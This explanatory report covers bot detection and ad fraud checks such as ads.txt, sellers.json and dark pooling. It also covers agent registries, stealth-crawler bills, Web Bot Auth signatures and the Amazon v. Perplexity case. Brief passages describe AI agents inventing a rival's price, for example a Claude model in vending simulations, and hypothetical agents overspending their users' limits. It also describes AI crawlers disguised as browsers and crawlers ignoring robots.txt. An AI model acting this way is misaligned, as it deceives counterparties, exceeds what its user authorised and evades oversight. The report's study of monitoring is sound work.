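The bot-detection company DataDome used its own bots instead of relying on old records. In June 2026 it sent ten bots to the homepages of 21,491 heavily visited websites in 15 industries. Rijo (2026) reports in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* that only 2.4% of the sites (about 500) stopped all ten, while 65.3% (about 14,000) let every one in without a block or a challenge.

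DataDome sells protection against bots, so it benefits when other companies' websites look vulnerable. No outsider has audited its figures. The company also chose the bots and decided what counted as stopping them. An equally careful test with ten different bots could have produced very different percentages.

The test is good evidence that ordinary bots can load most popular homepages. It is weaker evidence that the sites failed to detect them, because DataDome could see only whether a site reacted. A shop may knowingly let a bot read its homepage and then check it at login or checkout, where fraud would cost more. An advertising filter may likewise act only after the ad has run.

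A perfect score may not be desirable. If one of the ten visitors behaved like a customer's shopping agent, a shop that wants customers who use such agents would be right to let it in.

### What a test with AI agents would need

Tests of ad filters are easy to score because an advertiser paying for human viewers does not want to be charged for any bot. A shop's monitor has the harder task of determining whether an agent is acting within its user's instructions and whether it is telling the truth, so a tester needs to know the answers to both questions for every visit.

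Suppose a tester sends agents to attempt 300 purchases from the saucepan shop. In 100 the agent behaves honestly, in 100 it tries to spend more than its user allowed, and in 100 it invents a rival's lower price. The monitor should accept the honest purchases and stop the others. The tester should report separately how many honest purchases the monitor stopped and how many of the others it accepted, because a monitor that refused every agent would catch all 200 bad purchases but also block all 100 honest ones.

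Even with no misses on the 100 invented prices, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3%, by the same rule of thumb. The tester would need about 300 such cases, again with no misses, to lower that limit to 1%. The cases would also need to differ from one another, because agents vary their wording and tactics.

**Permission.** HTTP Archive and URLScan.io had their own reasons to visit the pages in Adalytics' report. A tester whose agent lies to a shop has no such reason, and could cost the shop money or be accused of fraud. The shop should agree in advance to the kinds of false statements the agent may make, a spending limit and a way to reverse the orders. The people who run the monitor should not know when the test will happen, since they might watch more carefully during it.

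The shop's consent does not cover others who might bear a cost, such as a supplier that ships goods for a test order or an advertiser whose ads the agent loads. The agreement should also let the tester publish the results. Otherwise the shop could suppress a bad score, and DoubleVerify's lawsuit shows that publishing criticism of a monitoring company can be expensive.

Once a test bot is public, a monitoring firm can add it to a list and pass the next test without getting better at detecting other bots, so later tests need new bots. But if the new bots are kept secret, nobody else can replicate the tests. DoubleVerify fairly made this objection to the part of Adalytics' work that used the unnamed crawler.

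The Media Rating Council offered a sensible compromise when it invited Adalytics to identify the crawler privately so that the council could investigate. A tester of AI agents could similarly give new cases to an independent auditor, use them for a limited time and then publish them. The tester would also have to replace the agents used in the tests, because a monitor that recognises this year's shopping agents may do badly with next year's.

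Adalytics could see labels in page code but not the final decisions behind them, and DataDome could see only whether a website stopped its bots. A tester of agents needs the monitor's verdict on each visit and the time it was made, because the monitor may revise it as more evidence arrives. Publishing these details would help dishonest operators learn what gets through, so the shop could release them only to the auditor, after the test has ended.

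The tester also needs to know what the shop's software did with the monitor's verdict and who paid. If the monitor correctly flagged an invented price but the pricing program gave the discount anyway, the shop would need to fix the pricing program, and buying a better monitor would waste money.

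## Publishing who is allowed to sell

A filter checks the visitor, mostly using signals from the visitor's own device. A buyer can also check the seller, and a public list may be enough for that. In 2017 the IAB Tech Lab introduced ads.txt, a text file in which a website names the companies that may sell its ad space. A buyer's software can read the file and reject offers from anyone else.

### Newspapers look for counterfeits of themselves

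The Financial Times could spot fake video ad space unusually easily because it did not sell video ads through automated auctions, so any video space auctioned under its name had to be counterfeit. In September 2017 it found fake video space on 15 ad exchanges and fake display space on 10, from a total of 300 accounts, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *FT warns advertisers after identifying jaw-dropping levels of domain spoofing* (2017). The amount of fake video space offered in one day equalled what the real site supplied in a month.

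The newspaper valued the fake ad space at £1 million a month. Advertisers may have lost less, because some of it probably never sold. Digiday reported that six platforms each listed between 70,000 and 12.6 million "potential impressions" under the newspaper's name, which include unsold space.

At the end of October the Financial Times retested the exchanges by spending $500 on ad space being sold as its own. By then 24 of the 25 exchanges had stopped selling fake space, according to Digiday's *The Financial Times got 24 ad exchanges to stop spoofing its site*. The newspaper had been setting up ads.txt, but it had also confronted the exchanges and published its findings, so the retest cannot show which of these worked.

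News UK tried a similar test that December. Digiday's *News UK finds high levels of domain spoofing* reported that the publisher stopped its own automated sales from 3 a.m. to 5 a.m., and buyers still made 2.9 million bids an hour for ad space offered under the names of The Sun and The Times. The test is good evidence that the fakes existed, but much weaker evidence for the publisher's estimate that advertisers wasted £700,000 a month, because it covered only two hours in the middle of the night and most bids do not lead to a purchase.

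### How a buyer runs the check

When IAB Tech Lab (2017) launched ads.txt in May 2017, it promised a tool that "will prevent the sale of counterfeit and unauthorized impressions". *Ads.txt Specification Version 1.0* (Richter and Levitte, 2017), which followed in June, aimed only at "some of the fraud scenarios related to counterfeit inventory".

A publisher posts the file on its own website, so a buyer can assume that the publisher wrote it. One of the specification's sample lines reads:

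`greenadexchange.com, XF7342, DIRECT, 5jyxf8k54`

The first field names an exchange and the second gives the seller's account there. The third is "DIRECT" if the publisher controls the account, or "RESELLER" if the publisher has authorised another company to sell through the account. The optional last field identifies the exchange to a certification body.

Suppose this is the only line in the cooking site's file. When the cookware company's buying platform receives a bid request in the site's name, it compares the exchange and account in the request with those in the file. The platform normally uses a saved copy of the file, which it refreshes every seven days unless the site asks for a different interval.

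| Exchange offering the space | Seller's account | Result |
|---|---|---|
| greenadexchange.com | XF7342 | Accepted: both fields match, so the platform may bid |
| greenadexchange.com | QK1180 | Rejected: the site has not listed this account |
| blueadexchange.com | XF7342 | Rejected: the site has not listed this exchange |

A fraudster can copy both the site's name and the account number. But the exchange pays whoever owns the account, so a fraudster who used XF7342 would send the money to the cooking site. This makes the check much harder to cheat than one that relies on a browser's name, which the sender can change without losing anything.

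The check has a large exception for websites with no ads.txt file. For these sites, the specification tells buyers not to treat any seller as unauthorised. A publisher that doesn't post a file therefore gets no protection, and a fraudster can look for such sites to impersonate.

### Naming the companies in between

Ad space often passes through several companies before an advertiser buys it. In AdExchanger's *Meet Sellers.json, It's Like Ads.txt But For The Buy Side*, Jud Spencer of the buying platform The Trade Desk explained that ads.txt was never meant to identify all of them. IAB Tech Lab's *sellers.json* describes two further records that the industry finalised in July 2019.

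Sellers.json is a public file in which an exchange lists the accounts it may pay. It includes each account owner's name and domain, and identifies the owner as a publisher, an intermediary or both. The bid request also contains a supply-chain record. Each company that handles the payment adds an entry to this record with its own identifier and the seller's account number, according to *A Network Routing Approach to Supply Path Optimization in Programmatic Advertising* (2026).

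Suppose the cooking site sells through a selling platform, which resells the space on an exchange. The buyer starts at the end nearest to itself:

1. The exchange's sellers.json file should show that the account offering the space belongs to the selling platform.
2. The selling platform's own file should show that the account one step back belongs to the cooking site.
3. The cooking site's ads.txt file should authorise both accounts.

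*A Network Routing Approach* calls the resulting record "immutable", which is too strong. Each company writes its own entry, and an exchange may mark an account's owner as confidential, which prevents the buyer from finishing the check. Some buyers also check only the company nearest to them, as happened with NewsJunkie's fake television audience.

### Adoption and compliance

*A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard* (Bashir, Arshad and colleagues, 2019) is the most thorough study of the early years. The researchers collected ads.txt files 26 times between January 2018 and April 2019, starting from a list of the 100,000 most popular websites. The share of sites with a file rose from 12.7% to 19.7%. Many of the sites without a file carried no auctioned ads, so they had no reason to publish one. Among sites that carried auctioned ads, the share rose from 46.6% to 62.3%.

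Popular sites were far more likely to adopt the file. Among the top 1,000 sites, 87% of those with auctioned ads had one, compared with 3% among the bottom 1,000. Google had given publishers a strong reason to adopt it by announcing that, by the end of 2018, buyers using its exchange would get only authorised space by default.

Bashir and colleagues also loaded pages from these sites and traced which companies had sold the ads. In April 2018, 46% of publishers with a file had all their observed sales go through companies on their lists. A year later, 77% did. This suggests that buyers were increasingly using the files, but the measure is lenient. The researchers compared company names and not account numbers, so the second request in the table above would have counted as compliant.

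The method also could not detect spoofing, because the researchers visited real websites and a spoofer sells ad space that the real website does not have. They had wanted to become a publisher and test the exchanges directly, but every exchange they contacted refused to work with a site without millions of visitors.

The 3ve figures given earlier are better evidence. A buyer that ran the check could have rejected about four in five of that scheme's requests without knowing anything about the infected computers behind them.

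*One String to Rule Them All* (2026), a study of privacy choices, tried to fetch the file from 7,727 publishers and got a valid one from 2,412, or 31.2%. The two studies chose their websites differently, and the 62.3% from 2019 covers only sites with auctioned ads, so the lower figure does not show that adoption has halved.

### Careless and over-long lists

In Bashir and colleagues' data, the median number of valid lines in an ads.txt file rose from 25 to 40 in a year. A third of publishers had at least 100 lines and 1% had at least 1,000. Among the sites with the most sellers, ArcaMax, a news and features site, had the longest list, with 3,617 valid lines for 168 companies.

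About 10% of publishers had at least one badly formed line in their files. Of the 2,381 company domains in the files, 1,346 did not exist, often because someone had misspelled a real one. A misspelling mainly hurts the publisher, since buyers will reject its genuine seller.

An unnecessary line that works is more dangerous because it gives another account permission to sell. Adding one costs nothing and might attract another bidder, while deleting it might lose revenue. Few publishers can know what hundreds of resellers do with their accounts. According to *Welcome to the Dark Side* (2023), some publishers followed instructions to list accounts that they did not control. A dishonest seller can pass the check by becoming a client of one careless company on a long list.

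*The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq, 2022) compared publishers' files with the exchanges' sellers.json files for 251 misinformation websites and 251 other websites of similar popularity.

| Error in the publisher's file | Misinformation sites | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Lists an account that the exchange does not | 83% | 65% |
| Describes a reseller's account as direct | 64% | 51% |
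| Describes a direct account as a reseller's | 65% | 47% |
| Claims several accounts of one type where the exchange shows only one | 49% | 33% |

The researchers call the first error a "fabricated" account, but a closed account or a typing mistake would look the same. Errors are so common on ordinary sites that they are weak evidence about any particular publisher. A buyer that rejected every site with an error in its file would lose most of the market. As a result, many errors stay in place, and dishonest ones are hard to pick out.

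### Unrelated sites that share an account

A company with several websites can reasonably sell all their ad space through one account. When unrelated websites share an account, the industry calls it "dark pooling". The buyer may think it is dealing with a reputable publisher when its ad will appear somewhere else.

Vekaria and colleagues give the example of a respected sports site that has an account with a large exchange. A low-quality sports site, which the exchange would have turned away, offers the respected site a share of revenue to use its account, then lists the account in its own ads.txt file. The buyer's basic checks succeed because the exchange issued the account and the low-quality site lists it. The only clue is that the exchange registered the account to somebody else. A buyer that rejected requests for that reason would also block the respected publisher's sister sites.

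In February 2022 the researchers found 79,000 shared accounts in the files of popular websites. These accounts appeared on an average of 70 sites each, and the largest appeared on almost 9,000. About 8,700 were listed by at least one known misinformation site. These counts cover only what sites had written in their files, and anyone can list another company's account number. To find accounts in actual use, the researchers loaded 669 misinformation sites and searched the ad traffic for account numbers. They confirmed 297 shared accounts on 38 exchanges, and at least 203 of these accounts connected sites with different owners.

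Sharing an account is not always a sign of poor vetting. TownNews, which sells ads for local media, owned accounts in 313 of the pools, and none of those included a known misinformation site. JustPremium had 337 pools, and 84 included at least one such site. TownNews has a narrower set of clients, which probably makes them easier to vet, but a buyer could not have learned from the records which company was more careful.

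More than half of the misinformation sites in dark pools carried ads from well-known brands, compared with less than a third of those outside the pools. Pooling may not explain the whole difference, because sites that join pools may also be larger or better run. Still, eight of the 11 brands that replied to the researchers said they had neither known about the ads nor meant to buy them.

Because the lists are public, outsiders can check them for such problems without permission, which they cannot do with the secret filters that verification firms use. In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain*, Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq (2024) found 26,100 dark pools in published files and 1,300 in live page loads, then spent nine months warning publishers, ad networks and advertisers. Of the ad networks they notified, 81.6% reduced the number of pools. The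 researchers counted any reduction as a success, so many pools may have survived. The result still suggests that companies can fix at least part of the problem once someone points it out.

### A correct list can still accompany a bad sale

Ads.txt lets buyers check whether a seller has permission to use a website's name, which would have directly obstructed Methbot's counterfeit pages. It does not show whether a person is looking at the page. If bots visit the real cooking site, every record will match and the cookware company will still pay for ads that no person sees.

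Other information in the bid request may not reveal the bots either. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) examined 18 companies that supply identifiers for tracking visitors across websites. Seventeen failed to recognise a crawler that identified itself as a bot. A bid request for a worthless impression could therefore include both an authorised seller's account and an apparently useful visitor identifier.

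A listed seller may also misdescribe its own ad space. Adalytics' *Does Forbes operate "made for advertising" pages and transact mis-declared ad inventory?* reported that Forbes appeared to have run ads for almost seven years on a separate section of its website, with pages made mainly to carry ads. Hundreds of major brands bought space there. Forbes was authorised to sell ads on its own site, so a list of authorised sellers could not show advertisers which kind of page they were buying space on.

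### Registries for advertising agents

An agent that buys ads needs to check who operates the seller's agent, whose ad space that agent may sell and whether its offers are genuine. The IAB Tech Lab is working on all three in its Agentic Advertising Management Protocols (AAMP), which it named in February 2026. The Agent Registry, a public directory, is the part of AAMP that most resembles sellers.json. The lab's *Framing the Agentic Advertising Management Protocols (AAMP) Initiative* describes the registry as a framework for "agent identity, verification, and disclosure".

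The registry had ten entries in March, according to PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab's Agent Registry hits 10 with Amazon* (2026). One was the registry's own server, and all ten used the Model Context Protocol. A company must supply the agent's name, the company's domain and the address at which the agent accepts calls. The registry can then run three checks. It confirms that the company controls the domain through a code the company places in its domain settings, tests whether the agent's address responds, and looks up the company's number in the industry's privacy programmes.

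PPC Land reported that the domain, the legal entity and the privacy number must all agree before the registry approves an entry. But the legal name and the privacy number were optional fields, and only the entry for PubMatic, a selling platform, showed a privacy number. The other entries therefore gave a buyer less assurance than PPC Land's report suggests.

Other parts of AAMP concern what agents do after they have found each other. The plans for 2026 include standard agent profiles and sample buyer and seller agents, according to TechIntelPro's *IAB Tech Lab Releases Agentic Roadmap for Digital Advertising*. Version 2.3, released in July, is meant to stop agents from inventing prices. The Desk (2026) reported that any step that commits money must be deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same result, and that a person must approve spending outside set limits. These controls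 could prevent some of the false quotes seen in the vending-machine simulations, but only for agents built with them. The registry's three required fields do not show which software an agent runs on.

Most known use is still testing. The ad technology company Kochava offers a workspace for trying AAMP agents without making real purchases. In June the agency group WPP Media began testing a prototype buyer agent with Comcast, Disney, Fox, NBCU, Netflix and Paramount, according to MediaPost's *WPP Media Unveils Prototype For New 'Buyer Agent' Standard* (2026). In a separate trial, the agency Butler/Till and PubMatic said agents cut intermediaries' fees by more than 80% while meeting industry benchmarks for fraud, according to Digiday's *IAB Tech Lab accelerates push to make agentic AI more practical*. Both companies have an interest in that result, but if agents did reduce the number of intermediaries,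 there would be fewer links to check.

### Which weaknesses would return

The registry identifies an agent's operator but does not show whether a publisher has authorised the agent to sell anything. A rival standard, the Ad Context Protocol, addresses authorisation more directly. Scope3, Yahoo, PubMatic and three other companies launched it in October 2025. Publishers who use it are supposed to post a file called adagents.json, which names the agents that may sell their advertising space.

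The new file closes the largest gap in ads.txt. Sulvo's *adagents.json*, a help page from a company that sells ads for publishers, says buyer agents that follow the protocol skip any ad space the publisher has not declared. The protocol's own software, published by AdCP, reports an error if the file is missing. A fraudster would therefore gain nothing by posing as a site without the file.

If buyers had applied the same strict rule to ads.txt, they would have excluded 69% of the publishers in the 2026 privacy study. A publisher that loses sales until it posts a file may also copy whatever its ad company sends, and careless copying is one way that ads.txt lists filled up with accounts nobody had checked.

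The problem of shared accounts could also recur with shared agents. A small publisher is unlikely to run its own seller agent, so one intermediary's agent may represent thousands of sites. The new file distinguishes "direct", "delegated" and "ad_network" relationships, according to PPC Land's *ads.txt is ten years old. adagents.json wants to replace it*. These labels are more informative than the two in ads.txt, but they do not show a buyer how carefully the intermediary chose its clients.

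Neither the registry nor the file tests whether an agent is honest. The Claude model that invented a rival supplier's price for soda could have had a verified domain, a working address and a publisher's permission to sell. A buyer would still need to check the offer, for example by asking the rival to confirm the quote.

Publishers can at least limit the harm from a bad listing by using adagents.json to restrict an agent to particular ad positions, countries or periods. If they gave every permission an end date, an agent they had forgotten would lose its access without anyone having to find it in a thousand-line list.

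## Requiring and proving an agent's identity

A publisher's list of authorised agents helps a buyer only if the buyer can tell that the agent making an offer is the one on the list. Websites have the same problem with automated visitors. For three decades, most have relied on these visitors to give their names honestly and respect a posted notice.

### Notices and names that depend on good faith

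The notice is robots.txt, a text file in which a website asks automated visitors to stay away from some or all of its pages. If the cooking site wanted to keep out ClaudeBot, a crawler that belongs to the AI company Anthropic, it would write:

```
User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /
```

A developer can program a crawler to look for its own name in robots.txt and stay away, but the file does not block anything. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, found that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that the sites had disallowed, according to Rijo. AI companies also disagree about whether the file should apply when a user has asked for a page. According to PPC Land (2026), in December 2025 OpenAI removed the wording on compliance with robots.txt from its description of ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for ChatGPT users.

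Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, also wrote that a robots.txt file "cannot identify who is crawling." To identify a crawler, a site normally reads the user-agent string.

Anyone can copy a name into the string that a program sends to identify itself to a website. A 2026 security report described programs that probed websites for weaknesses from 824 addresses while posing as ClaudeBot, Anthropic's web crawler. A site that allowed ClaudeBot by name would have let them in, and anyone who checked the site's logs afterwards might have blamed Anthropic.

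Other operators do not identify their agents. PPC Land describes a test in which one question to the chatbot Grok set off 16 requests from 12 IP addresses, and every request imitated a person's browser. It also cites DataDome's rough estimate that 80% of AI agents do not identify themselves properly.

Without proof of identity, even a careful investigation can end in a dispute about who sent the traffic. Cloudflare reported that the AI search company Perplexity made 20 to 25 million requests a day with a declared crawler and another 3 to 6 million with an undeclared one that looked like Chrome (PPC Land, 2026). If Cloudflare is right, Perplexity hid between a tenth and a quarter of its crawling. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's.

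Some operators, including Google for its search crawler, publish the IP addresses their crawlers use so that a site can check a visitor's address against them. This check would expose a scanner that claimed to be Google's crawler but connected from someone else's server. It is less useful for agents that share a cloud provider's addresses with thousands of unrelated programs, and it cannot identify an agent running on its user's computer, which connects from a household address.

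### Two bills against hidden bots

Two bills would make disclosure compulsory. The New York State Senate's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026) would protect news sites, while the U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), H.R. 9915, would protect websites in general. Both name AI agents in their definitions. Unlike California's SB 1001 and Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, neither bill depends on whether the agent addresses a person. The agent would have to make the disclosure to the site even if only the site's software read it.

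Publishers have pushed for agents to be required to identify themselves and to prove their identity. The News/Media Alliance's *First in the Nation Legislation* says that local newspapers and broadcasters often face millions of bot hits a day. According to TollBit, sites had one AI bot visit for every 200 human visits in early 2025 and one for every 31 by the end of that year.

New York's Senate approved its crawler bill by 60 votes to 1 on 2 June 2026, and the Assembly passed it three days later. The bill still needed Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, although some headlines announced a ban. It was still unsigned in mid-October, according to Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026), in *Web Scraping Digest*. Clark (2026), in *Full list*, reported that Hochul had decided another 61 bills by 23 November, and that her 21 vetoes included a bill requiring generative AI systems to warn users about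 inaccurate answers. The crawler bill's fate remained unconfirmed in early December. Hochul had also negotiated changes to at least five bills in the November batch, so if she signs the crawler bill, the law may differ from the text that passed.

The federal bill is at a much earlier stage. Two Republicans and a Democrat introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the official U.S. House record shows that it went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce.

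| | New York bill | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | News sources with at least 1,000 monthly users in New York | Any website, digital platform or online service |
| What the visitor must disclose | Software, version, company and all possible uses of the content | Identity, purpose and any proposed use of the content |
| Harm required | The bot would burden the site's operation or cause it economic harm | The bot is reasonably likely to burden the site's technical or commercial operation; no harm required if it deliberately poses as a person in connection with generative AI |
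| Maximum penalty | $15,000 a day for each violation | $53,000 for each violation |
| Who can sue | State attorney general | Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general |

Under New York's bill, a news source must inform the public in a way comparable to journalism, spend substantially on original content, publish at least monthly and have a process for correcting errors. It does not have to be a newspaper. The cooking site might qualify if it tests its recipes and corrects them, but the shop that sells the saucepan would not.

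New York's disclosure duty is also harder to meet. The operator must put its company's name and the software's version in the user-agent string, and separately disclose every purpose the content "could be used for". No company can list everything a general-purpose agent might do with a recipe. The federal bill's disclosure covers the "proposed" use, which an operator can state. But the bill expressly does not authorise the Federal Trade Commission to issue regulations, so the commission could not use it to set a standard format for the disclosure.

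Unlike a simple duty to register, the two bills take harm into account. Under New York's bill, an undeclared crawler that loads three articles and costs the newspaper nothing breaks the disclosure rule, but its operator faces no penalty. PPC Land points out that the attorney general need not prove that any person has been injured. That clause makes enforcement easier, but the prohibition still covers only crawlers used in a way that would harm a news source. The attorney general would apparently have to show that the crawling was harmful in kind, but not that a newspaper had lost money.

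Martinez and colleagues note that the bill does not define what counts as a single violation. An operator that sent an undeclared crawler to ten news sites for 30 days could owe up to $450,000 if this were one continuing violation, or up to $4.5 million if each site counted separately. The range is even wider under the federal bill, where the maximum penalty for a thousand hidden visits could be $53,000 if they counted as one violation, or $53 million if each visit counted separately.

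Both definitions include any "client" or "user agent" that accesses a website, and engineers use both terms for ordinary browsers. Chrome sends its name and version but doesn't disclose why its user wants to read an article, so on a literal reading, anyone using Chrome is running a stealth bot. A court would probably reject that reading, but an agent inside a browser would be harder to classify, because the same program loads some pages for a person and others for the agent.

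It is also unclear who would be responsible for such an agent. New York's bill applies to an "operator" that deploys a crawler, and an operator can be an individual. A person who asks a browser's agent to collect news articles might therefore be liable for a user-agent string that only the browser's developer can change. The federal bill would more easily cover the developer, because it applies to anyone who deploys a stealth bot, directs it or causes its deployment.

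### Exchanges the bills would miss

The federal bill would cover much of what the human-facing rules leave out, as the table shows for an agent that does not identify itself.

| What the agent does | New York bill | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a newspaper article for its user | Prohibited if it would harm the newspaper | Prohibited if harm is likely or the operator deliberately makes it look human |
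| Orders a saucepan from a shop's website | Does not apply | Prohibited if harm is likely or the operator deliberately makes it look human |
| Clicks an ad on the cooking site | Applies only if the site is a news source and would be harmed | Prohibited if harm is likely or the operator deliberately makes it look human |
| Bargains with a seller's agent over the internet | Does not apply | Arguable; the seller's agent may be an "online service" |
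| Bargains with another agent inside one company's system | Does not apply | Probably does not apply |

The most notable change concerns fake clicks, because a hidden bot that clicks ads could burden the "commercial operation" of a website or an ad service. Methbot's programs would probably have met that test. An extra civil penalty would hardly have worried operators who were already committing wire fraud, but it might influence how a legitimate company's agent identifies itself.

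Two agents that negotiate through a shared platform may never visit a website in the ordinary sense. If they call each other's tools through MCP, the federal bill's reference to an "online service" could cover those calls, but the bill's drafters clearly had web pages in mind. New York's bill would cover the calls only if one of the tools belonged to a news source, such as a newspaper that lets agents search its archive.

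Both bills place the duty on the visitor, so a fake shop would not have to tell an agent that came to buy a saucepan anything, including its real name. Once an agent has honestly disclosed who runs it and why it has come, neither bill prohibits it from falsely claiming that a rival offers a lower price.

The larger difficulty is enforcement. Both bills would require a "valid and accurate" user-agent string, so the scanners that posed as ClaudeBot would have broken the rule. But someone would still have had to discover that the name was false and find out who had sent it.

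### Signing a request

A digital signature lets a site check the name an agent gives instead of trusting it. The company that runs the agent creates two linked numbers, called keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. It publishes the other key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to make one.

A toy version with very small numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose the message is the number 2, the private key is 7, and the public key consists of the numbers 3 and 33. The company raises the message to the power of its private key, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

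2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of **29**

The signature is 29. The shop raises it to the power of 3, from the public key, and again divides by 33:

29³ = 24,389, which leaves a remainder of **2**

The result matches the message, so the signature is valid. If someone changed the message to 5 on the way, the shop would still get 2 from the signature and notice the difference. Anyone could work out this private key, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. Real systems use enormous numbers, and often different mathematics, to make that impractical.

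The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a way to attach such signatures to web requests in 2024. The standard is called HTTP Message Signatures, or RFC 9421. It lets the sender choose which parts of a request to sign. Web Bot Auth, a set of IETF drafts, applies it to bots and AI agents. If a shopping agent visited the saucepan shop, the process would work like this:

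1. **Publishing the key.** The agent's operator puts its public key in a directory, a small file at a standard location on its own website.
2. **Choosing what to sign.** The operator's software lists the parts of the request that the signature will cover. These include the shop's domain, the time of signing, an expiry time, an identifier for the key and a label marking this as a Web Bot Auth signature. The drafts recommend an expiry within 24 hours.
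3. **Signing.** The software signs that list with the private key. It adds the signature to the request, along with the list and usually the location of the directory.
4. **Checking.** The shop gets the public key from the directory or from a saved copy. It rebuilds the list from the request it received and tests the signature against it.
5. **Deciding.** If the signature is valid and has not expired, the shop knows which operator's key signed the request. It can then admit the agent, limit it or turn it away.

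The scanners could copy ClaudeBot's name, but they could not have produced a signature that matched a key in Anthropic's directory. Signatures would have helped a site only if the real ClaudeBot signed all its requests, because otherwise the site could not treat an unsigned visit as a forgery. Ads.txt has a similar gap for sites that post no file.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed the listed parts of the request for that site. A thief who copies the key can also produce valid signatures until the operator withdraws the key. The directory connects the key to a domain name, but a dishonest company can buy a domain and publish a key as easily as an honest one.

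The signature may not cover the order itself. The drafts allow a signature that covers little more than the shop's domain and the signing details, which is enough to show where the visit came from. If an agent ordered one saucepan and a company relaying the request changed the quantity to 100, that signature would still pass. RFC 9421 also allows the operator to sign the page address and a digest of the order, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. A shop that accepts binding orders from agents should require signatures that cover both.

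Someone who captures a signed request might also send it again before it expires. The operator can include a random number, called a nonce, in each request so that the shop can reject a second request with the same number. But the shop has to store the numbers it has already received, and a busy site may skip this check for ordinary page views.

The signature also does not show that the agent will behave well or that its user has approved the purchase. If the agent lied to a supplier, a signature would at least make it hard for the operator to deny having sent the message, and a supplier that caught the lie could recognise the same operator next time. The user's permission needs a separate record. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed "mandates" that set out what a user has authorised, such as one saucepan for up to $30.

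The technique suits agents that run on their operator's servers, where the operator can protect the key. It is harder to use for an agent in a browser on someone's laptop, because a technically skilled user could extract a key stored in the program and use it to sign other traffic. The operator could instead sign each request on its own server and return the signature to the laptop, but it would then learn which sites the user's agent visits.

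### Who signs and who checks

Several large companies adopted Web Bot Auth in 2025, while it was still a draft. OpenAI began signing requests from ChatGPT's agent, and Amazon's cloud business offered signing to developers whose agents use its hosted browser. Cloudflare and Akamai, which relay traffic between many websites and their visitors, can check the signatures, so the sites do not have to write their own software to do so. Visa used the same method in a protocol that helps shops recognise agents acting for a customer.

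These announcements show that signing is practical, but not what share of agent visits carry a valid signature. An operator that wants its agent to pass as Chrome has no reason to sign.

The advertising industry has tried signatures, with discouraging results. IAB Tech Lab designed ads.cert so that publishers could sign details in a bid request, such as the site's name, and buyers could check them against the publisher's public key. Methbot's operators could not have forged those signatures, because they did not hold the newspapers' private keys. But ads.cert depended on OpenRTB 3.0, which few companies adopted, so buyers had few signatures to check. Ads.txt spread much further, probably because a publisher could post a file in an afternoon without waiting for every company in the chain to rebuild its software.

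Web Bot Auth has a better chance because it needs only the operator and the site to take part, and a few intermediaries can check signatures for many sites. The incentives are less favourable, since an operator gains from signing only when signed visits get better treatment than unsigned ones.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an AI agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon complained that Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and had kept sending it after Amazon asked the company to stop.

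A federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon in March 2026, as PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026) reported. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. It found that Amazon was unlikely to show that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. In the court's view, the user is the one who accesses the site, through the agent.

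Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). That is the latest ruling, and the lawsuit continues.

Amazon has good reasons to know who is at its checkout. If an agent orders the wrong item, Amazon may have to handle the return. Amazon also sells ads on its site, and an agent that looks like Chrome can be counted in the audience that advertisers pay for. Perplexity is a separate company with its own commercial interests, so a customer's permission does not obviously settle whether Amazon must admit Perplexity's agent. The Ninth Circuit held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that a company needed more than its users'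 permission to enter their Facebook accounts after Facebook had told the company to stop.

Perplexity responds that the agent works for the customer and should have the customer's permissions. People already use software to fill in forms, remember passwords and read pages aloud without needing the shop's approval for each program. A customer could also ask a friend to order the saucepan without telling the shop. This argument is strongest when the agent runs on the customer's own computer, uses the customer's own login and does only what the customer asked.

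The court decided whether Amazon was likely enough to win under hacking laws to justify banning Perplexity's AI shopping agent before trial. Courts in other parts of the country need not follow the ruling. It does not require Amazon to serve agents, and Amazon can still try to detect and refuse them, or sue over its terms of use. Rijo (2026) goes further than the ruling in concluding, in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, that no statute now lets retailers bar agent traffic.

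The decision also leaves room for a disclosure rule. Even if a court treats the agent's visit as the customer's own, a legislature can require the agent to identify itself, much as an auction may require someone bidding for another person to register. If H.R. 9915 became law, Perplexity could be liable for deliberately making its agent look like a human visitor, whether or not Amazon won its argument about access. But only the Federal Trade Commission or a state, not Amazon, could bring a case under that bill.

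### Privacy and the people who need to stay hidden

The digital rights group EFF and other civil society organisations asked Hochul to veto New York's bill. EFF argues that anonymous crawling supports journalism, security research and privacy tools. For example, the news site The Markup used crawlers that looked like ordinary Firefox browsers to show that Amazon ranked its own products above better-rated competitors. Amazon might have shown different results to a crawler that identified itself.

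New York's bill would not have covered that investigation, because Amazon is not a news source. The federal bill could have covered it, and The Markup would then have needed to show that its crawling was unlikely to burden Amazon's technical or commercial operation. Amazon might have argued that the whole purpose of the crawling was to damage its business.

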